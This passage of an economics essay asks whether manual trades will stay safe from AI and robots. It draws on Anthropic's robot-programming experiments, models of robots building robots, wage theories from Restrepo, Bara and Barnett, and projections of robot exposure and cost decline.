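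### AI as a robot engineer

AI can also shorten the refuge by speeding up the work of roboticists. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this with eight of the company's researchers, none experienced with robots. In August 2025 they split into two teams, and each tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where the other team got stuck and needed a hint.

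Claude could not do this work alone in 2025. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported a repeat experiment in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming itself. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

| | Time for the four tasks all completed | Lines of code written |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
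| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back, which people had done with a handheld controller and some practice. In this one small experiment, the programming became about nineteen times faster in under a year, but the physical skill remained unsolved. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably fetch the ball with more time and better supporting software, since a researcher with more robotics experience had programmed the robot to do so.

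There is less evidence that AI can design robots. The closest result is a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which Astra wrote a program to play the piano with two simulated robot hands. The program set 45 joint commands every twentieth of a second, and Astra improved it through practice runs without seeing a solution. That is difficult control engineering, but people had designed the hands. Williams also describes a car transmission that Astra modeled in design software, but a part that looks convincing in a digital model can still break under load.

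Williams expects roboticists to use Astra mainly to create simulated environments and training data, which would ease the data shortage. Astra would help less with touch and grip, which simulators still reproduce poorly.

None of these experiments tested whether a machine lasts. A robot hand for construction work has to survive dust, water and years of gripping. Running one continuously for 10,000 hours takes about fourteen months, however quickly an AI system designed it. Engineers can test many designs at once and overload them so they fail sooner. AI may reduce the number of rounds of testing more than the length of each round. Anthropic itself cautions that controlling existing hardware is very different from designing and building new hardware.

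Better control could also make up for a robot's poor hands. Split-hook prostheses have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, yet some people who use them farm, weld and work in construction. They have learned to use a simple tool well, and a capable AI controller might do the same with a simple gripper. This answers part of Brooks's argument about touch, but it doesn't cover work that people do by feel, such as tightening a connector they can't see behind a cabinet.

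### Robots that build robots

Even an excellent robot would not affect most manual jobs until factories had built millions of copies. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that factories could reach that scale quickly. Their paper, which they call a rough research note, assumes that AI has already automated cognitive work and describes three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs manual workers. A worker might wear a camera and earpiece while an AI system explains which valve to close and which part to order. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold because workers would be twice as productive, organizations would run three times as well, and twice as many people would do manual jobs. Automating office work would therefore create a temporary boom in manual work. But the same instructions would let newcomers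 do jobs that now take years of training, so an experienced electrician would have more work but also many more competitors.

In the second stage, robots replace those workers, including the ones who build robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with current physical technology, the robots and the factories that make them could double in number about once a year, and they expect the doublings to get faster from there. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would assemble materials at very small scales. This stage is the most speculative, but manual workers would have lost most of their jobs before it.

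Even if the number of robots doubled every year, growing from 10,000 to 100 million would take a little over thirteen years. Existing factories could shorten that by using human workers to build the first few million, as they do with cars. A robot industry needs the skills of miners, machinists and electricians, but not those of hairdressers or nurses, so it could grow very large while people still did hairdressing and nursing.

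The weak point in this case is that an industry can double only as fast as its slowest part. Twice as many robots need twice as many motors, chips and magnets, and eventually more mines and power stations. Some of those take years to build, and even perfect planning can't speed up physical steps such as concrete setting. Wear also slows growth, because if robots last only two years, much of the factories' output goes to replacing them.

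A single task that robots can't do might also keep output from growing, however much of everything else gets done. Economists call this a bottleneck task. Wiring may be one, since people still do most of the work of routing flexible cables through machines. Workers with such skills could be in great demand during the boom, but engineers would have an equally strong reason to redesign the machines so that nobody had to route the cables.

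Current production of humanoid robots is tiny compared with the number of manual jobs. The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025. By 2026 the American companies Figure and 1X each had a factory that could make about 10,000 a year, and each planned to reach 100,000 within a few years. Tesla talks of converting a car line to make a million Optimus robots a year, but it missed its 2025 goal of 10,000. If all three American companies met their targets, they would make about 1.2 million robots a year, while the United States alone has tens of millions of manual jobs.

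These figures probably reflect weak demand more than an inability to manufacture. A humanoid that can't yet do paid work reliably has few buyers, so companies have little reason to build a million. Simpler robots that already do useful work have spread much further. Amazon has more than a million in its warehouses.

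## What manual work would pay, and when robots would undercut it

A firm will replace a plumber with a robot only if the robot costs less for the same work. High pay makes a manual job more attractive to workers, but it also makes the job easier for a robot to undercut. Economists have modeled what happens to such pay, though mostly for an economy where machines can already do everything.

### Pay when machines can do every job

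In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo assumes that computers, and the machines they control, can do any work given enough computing power. Computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing. He separates bottleneck tasks, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work. He suggests that bottlenecks may include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

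His main result is that machines end up doing every bottleneck task. If AI did all the office work and people did all the repairs, office output would grow with computing power, while the number of repairs would be limited by the number of repairers. Each extra repair would become more valuable, until it was worth using computers for repairs too, even if they needed enormous amounts of computing. People could still do repairs alongside the machines, but they would earn only what it would cost to have computers do the same work. Supplementary workers would earn less than the cost of automating their jobs, because otherwise someone would do so.

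Under this rule, Moravec's paradox would show up in pay. If replacing a plumber took a thousand times as much computing as replacing a programmer, and both competed with machines, the plumber would earn a thousand times as much. But as computing power grew, neither wage would keep up with the economy, and the labor share, the part of total income that goes to workers, would fall toward zero.

Workers as a group wouldn't necessarily be poorer than before. Restrepo points out that some of them could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so total wages in a competitive market can't fall below their old level. He admits this argument fails if they have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy.

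For someone choosing a trade now, the transition matters more than the end point. Restrepo expects pay to adjust gradually if computing power is what limits automation. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, workers in his model earn a large premium while nobody can automate their tasks, then lose it suddenly when the last of those tasks becomes automatable. Manual work looks more like the second case, because robot dexterity is still an unsolved problem. But pay might fall less suddenly than in the model, since factories would first have to build the robots.

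### Bara's permanent share for manual workers

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption and reaches a much better result for manual workers. He divides tasks into cognitive and physical ones and gives some physical bottlenecks an infinite automation cost. He then combines the two kinds of work in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which each input earns a fixed share of income:

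Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

Y is output, A is productivity, C is cognitive work, P is physical work and β is a number between 0 and 1. Machines take over C, people keep doing P, and labor's share of income settles at β. If β were 0.5, half of all income would go to manual workers permanently.

Bara's model assumes this permanence by treating the computing power needed to replace the worker as infinite, which is the point the two sides dispute. He justifies the assumption by possible physical limits on robots, such as energy use and the need to react in real time. But human bodies do the same work in real time on roughly 100 watts, so those limits can't rule out replacing workers in principle. He also shows that human labor can last when the computing power needed is finite, if computing power stops growing too soon, but that result depends on assuming that it stops.

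In Bara's numerical example, replacing physical work takes a finite amount of computing, and manual workers eventually lose their share of income. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Labor's share of income falls from 100 percent to 50 and then to zero.

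The 92-year figure probably rests on a mistake in the units, so it is weak support for a refuge lasting decades. Bara starts the example with 10^22 operations a year, but earlier gives about that figure as the world's AI computing capacity per second. With 10^22 operations a second, computers could do the physical work in the example after about six years. The example also covers only about 500,000 full-time workers, and replacing a larger workforce would take longer, so neither the 92 years nor the six is usable as a forecast.

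Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which tasks differ in complexity and machines automate the simplest first. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if complexity has an upper limit and machines reach it. Applied to manual work, this means that pay can stay high permanently only if there are always enough physical tasks that machines can't do, and not just because the tasks are difficult.

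### How wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, had already argued that scarce land and energy, which Restrepo treats as an exception, could push wages below what people need to survive. Investors can build more robots and factories, but they can't create more land. Barnett adds land to the Cobb-Douglas formula with an exponent c, the share of income that landowners receive. Doubling both the workforce (people and machines together) and the stock of capital then multiplies wages by 2^(−c). If c were 0.1, each doubling would cut wages by about 7 percent, and ten doublings would cut them in half unless better technology made up the difference. If robots doubled in number every year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate they could, those ten doublings would happen within a decade.

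Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited farmland held most people's wages near subsistence. Wages couldn't stay below that level because workers would starve, and the resulting labor shortage would push wages back up. Barnett argues that this floor disappears when machines can do all human work, because the lowest possible wage then depends on the cost of running a machine.

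A common reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it guarantees only some gain from trade, which may be too small to buy food.

He thinks innovation could keep wages rising for many years after such machines arrive, but he guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. If they did, people might still live well on dividends or government payments, but manual work would no longer be a refuge because nobody could live on the pay.

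Barnett's argument applies to machines that can do both physical and cognitive tasks. Until robots can do physical work, manual workers are a scarce resource that investors can't multiply, so the same reasoning suggests their pay should rise.

### A worked example of a manual boom

An invented example shows how far pay might rise. Suppose output is Y = 2CP/(C + P), where C is cognitive output and P is physical work done by people. Cognitive and physical work are harder to substitute for each other in this formula than in Bara's. The manual wage is what one more unit of physical work adds to output, or 2C²/(C + P)².

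| Situation | C | P | Manual wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AI raises cognitive output ninefold | 9 | 1 | 1.62 |
| Displaced office workers then double the manual workforce | 9 | 2 | 1.34 |
| The manual workforce doubles, but so far cognitive output has only doubled | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

When AI makes cognitive output abundant, manual pay more than triples. Manual workers' share of income rises from 50 to 90 percent, so Bara's constant share depends on his formula as well as his infinite cost. But however large C becomes, a manual worker's wage can't exceed 2, four times its starting level.

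Office workers moving into manual jobs would reduce the pay gain. In the last case they would eliminate it, because people lose office jobs before AI has made the economy much richer. The manual workforce could not grow much beyond double its current size, since physical tasks already fill 46 percent of US working time. Licensing rules, training and physical fitness requirements would slow the move into manual work, although AI guidance could shorten the training.

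Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models the US economy in 2030, points to this kind of pressure in its fastest-growing scenarios. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer in these, which would give them a reason to look for manual jobs. In the milder scenarios, wages stay flat or rise depending on the industry. But the model leaves out a future in which highly capable robots do much of today's physical work, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* points out, so it can't show how long manual workers would be safe.

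Once a robot can do a job, its cost caps the wage. Suppose a robot costs three times the original manual wage, or 1.5 in the units of the example. Employers would not buy it before the boom. But rising wages would give them a reason to buy it once manual pay passed 1.5, before it reached 1.62, even if robots had not become any cheaper. Pay could then rise no further, and it would fall as robots got cheaper.

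### What robots can do today, and at what cost

The best evidence on robots' ability and cost in real jobs is the robot exposure index that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic had its model Claude rate about 19,000 job tasks, then weighted them by working time and employment. The ratings distinguish between the settings in which robots can work.

| Where robots can do the task | Share of US working time |
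|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12% |
| Only in settings built for robots, such as assembly lines | 23% |
| Also in orderly human workplaces, such as warehouses | 10% |
| Also in unstructured settings, such as streets | 1% |
| All physical work | 46% |

Plumbers and electricians often work in occupied houses and half-finished buildings. A robot that can join pipes on a factory bench may be no use under someone's sink. As with Schaal's index, a language model produced the ratings, so some jobs may be rated wrongly.

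Robots cost no more than a human worker for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. Packing is among the jobs where they can compete on cost, and they can do 97 percent of packers' work, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the index.

Welding shows why such jobs are rare. Robots with cameras and AI can weld, but welders also move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the finished work. 최 reports that automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person. A firm might need several machines to do what one welder does. But it could still use robots to weld and keep a few people for the rest, so some welders could lose their jobs long before a robot could do the whole job.

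Anthropic also looked at the past 50 years and found that wages and employment fell more in jobs exposed to robots than in other jobs. This suggests robots can hurt workers well before they replace an occupation. But robots may not have caused the whole difference, because many factory jobs also faced foreign competition in those decades.

The workers most exposed today are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid. Their low pay gives them some protection, since a robot has to be very cheap to undercut them. A well-paid electrician has less of that protection and depends more on robots being unable to do the work.

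### How fast robot costs might fall

Anthropic projects that robots would take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10 percent of job tasks if prices follow past trends. According to 최, prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year. Over 40 years that compounds to about 70 percent, which matches the fall that *Physical AI*, a November 2026 article by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, gives as necessary. If prices fell by only 20 percent, robots would compete for just 0.8 percent of working time.

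Ten percent of all work is more than a fifth of physical work. Anthropic's fastest scenario, in which costs fall up to four times faster than before, reaches that level around 2040. A 70 percent fall over the 14 years to 2040 would average about 8 percent a year.

The projection depends heavily on the yearly rate. The next table shows how long it would take for a robot to cost the same as a worker, assuming the robot can do the job and the worker's pay stays the same.

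| Yearly fall in robot cost | Robot costs 3 times as much today | Robot costs 5 times as much today |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 36 years | 53 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 7 years |

If robots in a trade cost three times as much as people and their cost fell by 3 percent a year, a 20-year-old could spend most of a career there before robots became as cheap. If the cost fell by 10 percent a year, the same worker would face competition by about age 30. Rising wages would close the gap sooner. If manual pay grew by 2 percent a year while robot costs fell by 3 percent, it would close in about 22 years instead of 36.

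The historical record behind the 3 percent rate supports those who expect a long refuge. Motors, gears and sensors have to be manufactured, installed and repaired, and better software alone doesn't make that cheap. New robots may also need more human help than buyers expect. *Physical AI* notes that Amazon says its next-generation robotic warehouse needs 30 percent more people in some roles.

People who expect the refuge to be short can reply that the past trend predates general AI models that could control robots. As *Physical AI* explains, Anthropic measures cost per unit of work, so a robot that works faster or needs less supervision becomes cheaper even if its purchase price stays the same. AI could improve both quickly. The robot maker Figure says that in 30 unfamiliar homes, adding video of people to its training data raised the share of tasks its robot fully finished from 9 to 56 percent.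 If every attempt costs the same, the cost of a finished task fell by 84 percent. However, Figure is reporting on its own product, and a household robot that leaves 44 percent of its tasks unfinished is still unreliable. Playground's forecast that the cost of a finished task will fall roughly tenfold by late 2027 also depends mostly on fewer failures.

These savings run out, however. Suppose hardware makes up half of a robot's cost and falls by 3 percent a year, while software, supervision and failed attempts make up the other half and fall by 30 percent a year. The total would fall by an average of about 9 percent a year over the first decade. By then almost all of the remaining cost would be hardware, so the yearly fall would slow to near 3 percent. A robot that started at three times a worker's cost would take about 14 years to cost the same as the worker.

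A rate near 10 percent for the next decade is therefore plausible if AI keeps making robots faster and more reliable. A sustained 20 percent would also require much cheaper hardware, probably through the mass production that Davidson and Hadshar describe. Investors are betting on something faster than the old trend, and robotics startups raised a record $33 billion in the first half of 2026, but investors' hopes are poor evidence of what robots will cost.

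None of these rates applies yet to the 12 percent of working time spent on tasks that robots can't do at any price, which include much of nursing and general repair. Robots must become able to do this work before their price matters. Anthropic found that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, they still couldn't do about half of this work in 2060, and they would take over the other half only once they were cheap enough. If the speedup Playground has measured since September lasts, robots would reach both points much sooner.
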